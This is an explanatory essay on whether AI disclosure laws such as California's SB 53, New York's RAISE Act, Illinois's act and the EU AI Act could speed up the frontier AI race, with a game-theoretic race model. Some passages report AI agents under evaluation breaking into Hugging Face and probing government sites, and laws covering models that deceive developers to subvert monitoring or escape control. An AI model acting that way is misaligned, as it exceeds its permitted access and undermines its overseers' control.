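# Whether transparency mandates could speed up the frontier AI race

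## What disclosure laws make public, and what it means to speed up a race

An AI transparency mandate is a legal duty to disclose information about AI models or safety practices to the public or to an authority. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and the European Union has its own version in the AI Act. Legislators wanted governments and citizens to see serious risks early, but competitors can also read whatever is made public. A safety report that helps citizens understand how dangerous a new model might be may also help a rival laboratory estimate how capable the model is. A rival that learns it is behind might then work faster, cut its testing short or copy what it can.

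The same information could instead slow the race. Companies that want to slow down but fear that others won't might do so if each could see the others slowing too, which is usually called coordinated restraint. No study so far appears to measure how AI disclosure laws affect the pace of development. The texts of the laws show which facts companies must disclose, to whom and when, which narrows the possible effects. Any conclusion drawn from those texts about how companies behave is an inference that still needs evidence.

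### What "speeding up" can mean

Developers are in a race when each gains from reaching a capability before the others, or loses by reaching it late, and each considers the others' progress when deciding how much effort to put in. Ordinary competitors also watch each other, but timing matters much more in a race.

People who worry about speeding up the race may have any of three changes in mind. The first is a faster frontier pace, meaning the best capability advances more quickly. The second is faster catch-up, meaning developers behind the leader close the gap more quickly. The third is a loss of caution, meaning developers divert less time and effort from the race to make their systems safer.

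A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a leading laboratory releases a markedly better model every twelve months, after ten months of research and two months of safety testing, and its nearest rival matches each model nine months later.

If new investment cuts the research to eight months, the cycle takes ten months instead of twelve, and frontier pace rises by a fifth. Caution does not change, and the rival may still be nine months behind.

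Suppose instead that the leader keeps its old schedule while the rival, by studying what the leader publishes, learns to match each model in five months. Catch-up is now faster, but frontier pace is unchanged. The rival is a fast follower, a developer that reaches a known result soon after the leader by learning from the leader's work. The knowledge that the rival uses without paying for it is a spillover.

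Or suppose the leader notices the rival close behind and halves its testing to one month. Caution falls by half, but the cycle shrinks only from twelve months to eleven, so frontier pace rises by about 9 percent. If the laboratory tested each model while researching the next, the same cut would make every release a month earlier but leave the interval between releases unchanged. Someone who tracked only record scores would see almost no sign that the laboratory had halved its testing.

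So evidence about one of these changes is weak evidence about the others. The effect of a law also depends on what kind of fact it makes public. Knowing how a rival built its model mostly helps developers catch up. Knowing how far along the rival is could change any developer's speed or caution, including the leader's. Developers need to know how carefully a rival works if they are to show restraint, and for this purpose the detection lag (the time between a rival's action and others learning of it) matters a lot.

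### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the oldest of the three state laws and the model for the other two. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

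Most of the duties concern what the statute calls catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition also limits what competitors get to see. A developer must tell the public how dangerous its model might be in these respects, but not how well the model writes software or proves theorems, unless those skills bear on the danger.

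A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards according to the results of those assessments
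4. reviewing assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
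9. governing the company internally so that it carries out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

Nearly all of this is procedure. A competitor who reads it can learn which capabilities the developer treats as warning signs and what must happen before a launch, but will find little about how to train a better model. The verb "approaches" also allows general language.

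The rules on changing a framework matter more for restraint. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and, after any material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If a laboratory loosened its testing rules on 1 March, its rivals could read the change by the end of that month. A laboratory that kept its written rules but quietly ignored them would be breaking the law, though the statute sets no date by which outsiders would find out. It does forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That should make a published framework somewhat more believable to a competitor than a promise on a company blog.

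The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The requirements for every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, are minimal: the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. A system card or model card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model, can serve as the report if it includes this information.

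The assessment results are most useful to a rival. If a developer reports that its model gives expert-level help with a cyberattack, a competitor can infer that the model has reached a certain level of programming skill and compare its own model with it. But developers only have to publish summaries, and a competitor gets these no earlier than it might get access to the model itself.

The statute's definition of "deploy" reinforces that timing. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving the model to an outside group primarily for evaluation does not count, nor does internal deployment, so neither triggers a public report. In internal deployment, a developer uses the model inside the company, often months before release or without releasing it at all. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom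 vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties before training began and required annual audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 dropped both and attached most of its duties to release.

SB 53 instead has developers report the risks of internal models confidentially. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The public cannot get the summaries through a records request, because they are exempt from the California Public Records Act, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A competitor can therefore learn from a published framework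 how a laboratory intends to manage its internal models, but the law does not reveal what those models can do, even if one of them is the most advanced in the world.

A frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone faces imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, deaths or injuries resulting from stolen weights or loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymizes what it has reviewed. An incident it reviewed in February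 2027 would normally appear in the January 2028 report, about eleven months later.

SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The redaction clause does not require an official to approve redactions beforehand. Developers can therefore lawfully withhold technical detail they fear rivals would copy, so the worry that mandated documents hand over trade secrets looks weak on the text alone. But redaction cannot hide the existence of a released model, and a company that redacted every result would have to explain why.

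One of the legislators' findings bears directly on rivalry: "Greater transparency can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust." New York's legislators put the same sentence in their own law. Neither legislature explained in its law what kind of competition it meant. The drafters may have expected customers to favor safer products once they could compare them, which would reward caution. They may also have expected better information to help challengers catch up with incumbents. The sentence shows that both legislatures saw more competition as a benefit of disclosure, but it is not evidence that disclosure increases competition.

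### New York, Illinois and the European Union

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that text and replaced it with something close to SB 53. The two laws share the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, the ten subjects of the framework, the contents of the transparency report and the grounds for redaction.

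The remaining differences mostly favor the state. New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten subjects, while California asks how it "approaches" them. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A large developer needs the state's agreement to replace the three-month schedule for its internal-use summaries, and officials may share the summaries with other government bodies. The supervising office, part of the Department of Financial Services, may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements in its regulations, so New York could make more information public without a new statute.

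New York also adds a registration requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names its principal owners and contact persons. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may demand confidentiality, forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary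 and a redacted copy.

An audit of this kind supports restraint better than a self-written framework, because someone outside the company has checked whether its practice follows the written rules. However, audits are slow, and a lapse early in an audit year might not be discovered for more than a year. The auditor also examines compliance with the law and does not have to measure how far a laboratory has advanced. Illinois also requires developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in machine-readable form, "to facilitate verification of model claims". That will make it easier for anyone, including competitors, to compare developers.

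The European Union sends more of the detail to officials than the American state laws do. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the state laws because all of them generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. Under Article 53 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the provider of a general-purpose model keeps technical documentation and gives it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. The provider also publishes a summary of the training content. A stricter tier covers models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice, published by the Commission in 2025, asks signatories to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model in this tier. They publish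 summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The table sets out the American rules by type of information, with the European rule where it differs most.

| Item | Who receives it | When | What the developer or the state may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results | The public, as summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments by large developers; no duty to publish general test scores | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model | Trade secrets and details that bear on cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
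| Training compute | Nobody under the three state laws; the AI Office under the EU Act | No date in the states; on request in the EU | The whole figure |
| Safety practices | The public, through the framework; in Illinois also a redacted audit report | Framework changes within 30 days; audit report within 30 days of receipt | As for capability results |
| Internal models | A state office, as risk summaries from large developers | Every three months by default | Everything, as far as the public is concerned |
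| Incidents | A state office; later, anonymized totals in a yearly report | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours to an authority if life is in danger | The company's name and the individual report |

### Whether any law makes training compute public

Rivals could use a model's training compute, the number of operations that went into it, to judge how much of a developer's progress came from scale. This figure determines which models the three state laws cover, but none of the laws requires a developer to publish it. It is not among the ten subjects of the framework or the contents of the transparency report. New York's disclosure statement does not list it either, although the office may ask for further information in that form. Companies will have to calculate the figure themselves, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a guide to compliance, advises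 them to record their computing assumptions in a private coverage memorandum.

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires providers' technical documentation to include the computational resources used in training. That documentation goes to the AI Office, and the Act does not require providers to publish it.

New York's public list indirectly reveals a little about how much compute developers use. Every company on it has, by definition, trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Competitors already know this about the best-known laboratories, but they could learn something new from a newcomer's listing, because the definition includes developers that have only started a training run and intend to pass the threshold. Even then, they would learn only a lower bound on the compute used or planned.

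This could change, because from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. According to AGORA's copy of the text, one factor it must weigh is whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. That is hard to do with a compute threshold while developers' compute figures stay private.

The legislative digest that opens SB 53 mentions an existing California law that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. Training data has more to do with how a model is made than anything SB 53 itself requires.

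### Where the laws stand in December 2026

Only California's law, SB 53, is fully in operation. It has applied since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. A week later, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the three state laws together as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting.

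Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, after votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, as recorded in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when duties without their own start date begin, including transparency reports and incident reports. The framework and audit duties begin a year later, so there will be no Illinois data on the effect of audits before 2028.

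Not every state has adopted the template. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds died in the state senate this year after the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to it.

No federal statute overrides the state laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists the attempts so far to override them: a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a White House legislative framework, and a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December were still arguing over whether Congress should set a single national rule.

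Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill uses the same 10^26 threshold, and its original text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The ban would cover the core of all three state laws. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would replace the ban with a federal minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive.

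Her rewrite may also widen what developers have to disclose. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that the bill would extend disclosure and audits to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with few people involved. None of the state laws has a separate disclosure duty for that process. Few facts about a laboratory would interest its rivals more, because information about this process bears on how soon the laboratory's next model will arrive. Whether rivals would see the disclosures depends on whether the bill sends them to the public or to an agency, and Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

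## How much a legal duty adds to what rivals already know

A disclosure law can affect the race only by giving rivals information they would otherwise have lacked or learned later. Its contribution is the difference between what rivals know under it and what they would have known anyway. The length of the documents is a poor guide to that difference. A single number that rivals could not have guessed might change their plans, even if the other two hundred pages add nothing because rivals could have worked them out themselves.

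The effect of a legal duty also depends on when it requires disclosure. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January, uses it internally for six months and releases it in July. If rivals can buy access on release day and run their own tests within two weeks, a law that requires test results at release gives them that information at most two weeks sooner. A law that required the laboratory to publish results as soon as it had them would give rivals the information about six months sooner. The public reports under the three state laws are due at release, so their effect should be closer to two weeks. This estimate is inferred from the texts of the laws and depends on how good rivals' other sources are.

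### What rivals can learn without a law

Companies published system cards before any law required them, though unevenly. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that leading companies had promised the Biden White House reports on all significant new public models. In 2025 Google nevertheless released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. California's SB 53 prohibits both practices for the models it covers. The public therefore gets reports that would otherwise have been missing or some weeks late, but these add little for a competitor that has been testing the model since launch.

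A rival can usually learn more from the released model than from the report. Anyone with an account can give it the same tasks as their own model, compare the answers, and check its speed and price. The main exception is dangerous skills. Developers train released models to refuse requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, so a customer cannot easily find out how well a model could do these tasks. Developers can test versions without those refusals, and the risk summaries that SB 53 requires may draw on such tests. The law therefore covers some of the skills that are hardest for a rival to measure as a customer.

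AI companies already make a good deal public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual assessment of how much AI companies disclose, found that they tend to publish evaluations of both capabilities and risks, though often without the detail an outsider would need to repeat them.

Public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, let rivals compare many models on one scale. A high score can mislead if the model's training data included the questions or close copies of them. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. A cautious rival will discount published scores and trust its own private tests more. SB 53 does not specifically require companies to report the overlap.

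Large data centers are hard to hide. Satellite images show the buildings and cooling equipment, and builders apply for permits and power connections, so a rival can roughly estimate a site's computing capacity. Suppose this evidence points to a site that draws 1,000 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The site would then hold 800,000 chips, which could perform about 2.5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, or 25 times California's threshold. But if the company used nine tenths of the chips to serve customers and run experiments, a 90-day training run on the rest would reach only 2.5 × 10^26. Because the rival can't see how the company divides the chips among these uses, its estimate of any one model's training could be wrong by a factor of ten.

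Staff who change employers can fill some of these gaps. California law voids most noncompete agreements, so a researcher can usually move from one laboratory to another without a waiting period. Trade-secret law still forbids them to take code or confidential documents, but they will remember in general terms what their old team thought worth trying. That knowledge starts going out of date the day they leave. Investors and suppliers, who deal with several laboratories at once, may also learn a good deal about them.

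Leaks and espionage are the hardest sources to assess, because successful spying stays secret. They also help some rivals much more than others. A large state can run an intelligence operation against a laboratory for years, but a start-up or a university group cannot. A smaller American company may therefore not know something that a foreign government already does.

### What companies still keep to themselves

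The Transparency Index gives the best overall picture of what AI companies still don't disclose. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the compute used in a model's final training run. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

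The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the latest fall partly reflects a harder test. The researchers made the criteria for several indicators stricter in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, which gives the same caveat, reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025.

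Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use released models. The first two matter most to a competitor, but the state laws on frontier models don't require companies to disclose either, so these laws reveal little of what companies hide. A competitor still has to estimate the training compute of closed 2026 models from clues such as data-center capacity, and the training methods stay hidden unless the developer chooses to reveal them.

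A broader duty could add much more. For the 2024 edition of the Index, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. According to Wan and colleagues, the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and several disclosed their training compute and hardware for the first time. A law with penalties could presumably draw out more than a request from academics did. However, this evidence doesn't show what rivals did with the information.

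Wan and colleagues also found that companies that had signed the European Union's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than others. Most of the difference came from topics such as usage policies, which would hardly help anyone build a better model. The Code may not have caused the difference, because companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

Rivals cannot test models that a company is using internally before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, guessed in the group's April 2025 piece *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. This is one informed person's guess, and it is more than a year old. If it is still roughly right, the state laws leave most of that delay in place, because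 the summaries they require about internal models go to officials in confidence.

### xAI's complaint about a different California law

One developer has argued in court that mandatory disclosure under AB 2013, California's older statute on training data, would help its rivals. The law applies to developers of generative AI whether or not their models are at the frontier. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced how legislators weakened it. The original bill required "a description" of the data. After opponents objected that the terms were vague and trade secrets poorly protected, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a general range.

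xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in federal court to block the law. Its complaint says that AB 2013 forces the company to reveal trade secrets, in breach of the Fifth Amendment, and compels it to speak, in breach of the First. It says that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how xAI develops and trains its models, and that the law does not make clear what consumers would gain from the information. Shen and colleagues' account, which dates from January 2026, records the complaint but no ruling on it.

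A company that wants to strike down a law has a strong reason to exaggerate the harm, so the complaint is weak evidence about what rivals could learn. What other companies posted under the same law suggests that the disclosures can be very vague. According to Shen and colleagues, OpenAI published a short document that says it uses public data, data from partners, users and human trainers, and model-generated (synthetic) data. Google covered all its generative AI services in a similarly brief statement. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquires and processes data. A competent rival could have guessed nearly everything in the OpenAI and Google statements.

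Fuller disclosure might help rivals more. Shen and colleagues note that outsiders know little about the data that gave DeepSeek's R1 model its strong mathematical and coding skills, and they suggest that more openness about data could help new companies enter the market. They regard this as healthy competition, but it would also mean that rivals catch up faster, which xAI's complaint presents as a harm.

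The size of the dataset also helps a rival estimate compute. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations used in training is about six times the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) operations, or 6 × 10^25. If its developer disclosed only that it used between 10 and 100 trillion tokens, the estimate would run from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. A rival couldn't tell from that range whether the model passes California's threshold, and would still have to guess the number of parameters.

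### Kokotajlo's argument and the replies

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be bad for humanity. He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected that announcing a milestone would make a developer's rivals race harder, and that someone who cut corners on safety would win. By April 2025 he had changed his mind. He now expects that rivals "will be racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless" of what anyone announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American laboratories are doing even if the American public does not. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

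Kokotajlo's proposals go far beyond the state laws. Once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed benchmarks, it would have to publish its best internal results on every important measure of capability. It would also have to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it was still using internally. It would have to publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes its systems are not endangering the public, and let employees criticize the document openly. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner. He thinks people exaggerate this drawback, because China would learn most of it by spying anyway and because safety arguments do not help anyone build a stronger model. He also says he is not confident in his argument, and even less confident in any particular set of policies.

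The most directly relevant objection to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* came from a commenter in its thread on the forum LessWrong. The commenter wrote that American companies probably do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so the proposed disclosures could greatly speed up other American companies and developers of open-source models. The disclosures would point competitors to the right research direction, help them justify and secure very large investments, and give them material for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs. The commenter suggested that the real disagreement might be over the size of the speedup, which nobody in the thread quantified.

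A reply argued that a company would lose by revealing its secrets alone, but that legislators, whose rule would cover every company, should ask whether American companies would spend more on safety if their American competitors were further behind. Legislators would then have to weigh the answer against the other benefits of disclosure, such as involving people outside the industry. The reply added that investors and people in the industry already "basically know what is happening", while everyone else can dismiss the same news as hype because it lacks a credible source. If so, a law might change what politicians and voters believe much more than what rivals believe.

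One commenter raised three further possibilities but did not consider any of them especially strong. More sharing might speed up the whole field, or it might discourage companies from investing in new methods they could not keep secret. Companies that guard their secrets well may also be the ones that take safety most seriously, in which case forced openness would hurt them most. On distillation, one participant doubted that competitors would benefit if each outside researcher could generate only a limited amount of text.

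Some proposals try to separate risk information from technical secrets. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends that companies publish risk reports but redact key intellectual property that has little bearing on the risk. Outside experts without a conflict of interest would review the main steps. This could keep most of a company's methods private, but it would do less to hide how far the company had advanced, because readers cannot judge a model's risk without some idea of what it can do.

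### Whether rivals already know

Kokotajlo argues that rivals would learn the important facts anyway and that they are already working as hard as they can. If the first claim were entirely true, disclosure would have no effect on rivals. The second claim would not rule out an effect, because a developer already working as hard as it can could still use a rival's technical knowledge to get more from the same work, or move staff from safety testing to research.

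There is better evidence that developers know roughly how far along their rivals are than that they know their rivals' methods. Competitors can test released models, and another commenter in the thread argued that even a secret lead of three to nine months would be easy to guess at, because everyone knows which problems come next: longer tasks, better memory and fewer false statements. The low scores for training data and compute in the Transparency Index show that public sources leave out much of what a competitor would want to know, though they don't measure how much rivals learn privately.

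Companies also volunteer news about their internal work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned publicly that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the intended goals) and monitoring (checking that they do) well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September. Both OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 that they had paused parts of their training, although SB 53 does not specifically require them to announce a pause. But a company chooses what to volunteer and when, so rivals cannot treat silence as proof that nothing is happening.

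Kokotajlo's own forecast also suggests that the claim about knowledge will become weaker over time. He expects companies to improve their security and to confine knowledge of their best systems to a few teams. As they do, rivals will learn less from new hires and leaks, so a given legal duty will add more to what rivals know. He also predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will keep it secret partly because they fear that competitors would race harder to catch up. If he is right about that fear, laboratory leaders believe the theory that he has given up, though they could be mistaken about how their competitors would react.

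### Whether effort is already at its limit

Pachocki's warning gives some support to the claim about effort, since he describes the laboratories as moving at or near maximum speed. He is well placed to know how hard OpenAI is working, but less so for its competitors. The maximum can also rise. A company that is using every chip it has may be able to buy more next year if it can raise the money, and the LessWrong commenter expected disclosures to help with fundraising. A published result that persuades investors could therefore increase a rival's effort even if the rival is already working at its limit.

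The pauses of 2026 show that the leading laboratories can choose to go slower. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again and said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents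 Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

These pauses are consistent with Kokotajlo's claim that news about rivals cannot push effort much higher, because a company may have been working at full effort until an accident forced it to stop. OpenAI paused after its own systems had misbehaved, and there is no sign that a legally required disclosure by a competitor played a part. The pauses do show that speed depends partly on what managers consider safe. A laboratory that has paused can speed up again, so news that a rival is about to overtake it could tempt it to resume early. That last point is a deduction, and the accounts of the 2026 pauses contain no evidence for or against it.

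### The Epoch index before and after January 2026

Comparing the rate of AI progress before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 does not reveal whether the law had an effect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, put the rise in the best score since April 2024 at about 15 points a year. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, but almost five months of that period came before the law applied. If the law had made frontier pace a tenth faster, the best score would have been only about one point higher by September, too little to distinguish from the ordinary unevenness of model releases. Companies had also known the final text since September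 2025, and they probably began work on some of the 2026 models before January. Developers outside the law's reach cannot serve as a comparison group, because they can read the same public documents. Over the same months, companies changed their spending and methods, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, all of which could also have affected the pace. The best score also measures only frontier pace, so it would miss a change in catch-up or caution.

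## How knowing a rival's position changes speed and caution

No public data show how carefully a laboratory would have worked had it known less about its rivals, so researchers have studied the question with formal models. In these models, each competitor decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the researchers work out how that decision changes when competitors can see one another's capability. The results follow from the models' assumptions rather than from evidence about AI companies, and the two main models disagree. Publishing every competitor's capability makes a bitter race more dangerous in the older model, but in the newer one it makes the race safer unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

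### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6, so it loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8.

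The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In the example just given, the less capable team wins by taking fewer precautions, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The losers' safety levels have no effect, because only the winner switches its system on.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, measures how bad it is to lose. At e = 0 the team does not mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be purely commercial. For a company, e would be low if the runner-up could still sell a good product, and high if the winner took the whole market.

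Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, under three assumptions about information: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows all of them. A law that made developers' capabilities public would move them from the second case toward the third.

### Why the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity

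Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the difference the gap. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To draw level, the follower has to make up the whole gap by cutting safety, so it must go down to s − gap, and a hair lower to win. Winning in this way is worth about s − gap to it, since that is the chance that its AI works. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e in that case, so conceding is worth (1 − e)s. The follower is indifferent when

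s − gap = (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s = gap/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of s = gap/e, because if it were any safer, the follower would gain by undercutting it and the leader would lose the race, while being less safe would add unnecessary risk. When the gap is larger than e, the leader chooses s = 1.

With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, for example, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower could win by lowering its own safety to 0.2, which is worth 0.2, but letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, also 0.2, so it has no reason to try. The follower loses, yet its readiness to cut corners has held the leader's safety down to 0.4 and left a 60 percent chance of disaster. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the leader can take every precaution, because the follower would have to give up too much safety to gain by overtaking it. In this model, a distant laggard gives up only in the sense that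 it no longer tries to win by cutting safety. The model doesn't include the choice to abandon research or reduce spending.

### A worked example with two teams

Let there be two teams with e = 1, and let each capability be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

Teams that know nothing, even about themselves, are in the same position. If both choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2, because it now wins the races it would have lost by less than ε. Each extra win is worth s, so the gain is εs/2. The cut also makes its AI more likely to fail in the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. Since s cannot exceed 1, the gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams choose total safety and the probability of disaster is 0.

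Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, and the rival always sets its safety at half its capability, so a rival with capability y scores y/2. A team with capability x and safety s wins if y/2 is less than x − s, which happens with probability x − s. At e = 1 the team gets nothing unless it wins and its AI works, so its expected payoff is s(x − s), which is largest at s = x/2. The team's best reply is therefore to follow the same rule as its rival, and when both do, the more capable team always wins. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 2 is 4/3 on average, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the probability of disaster is 1/3.

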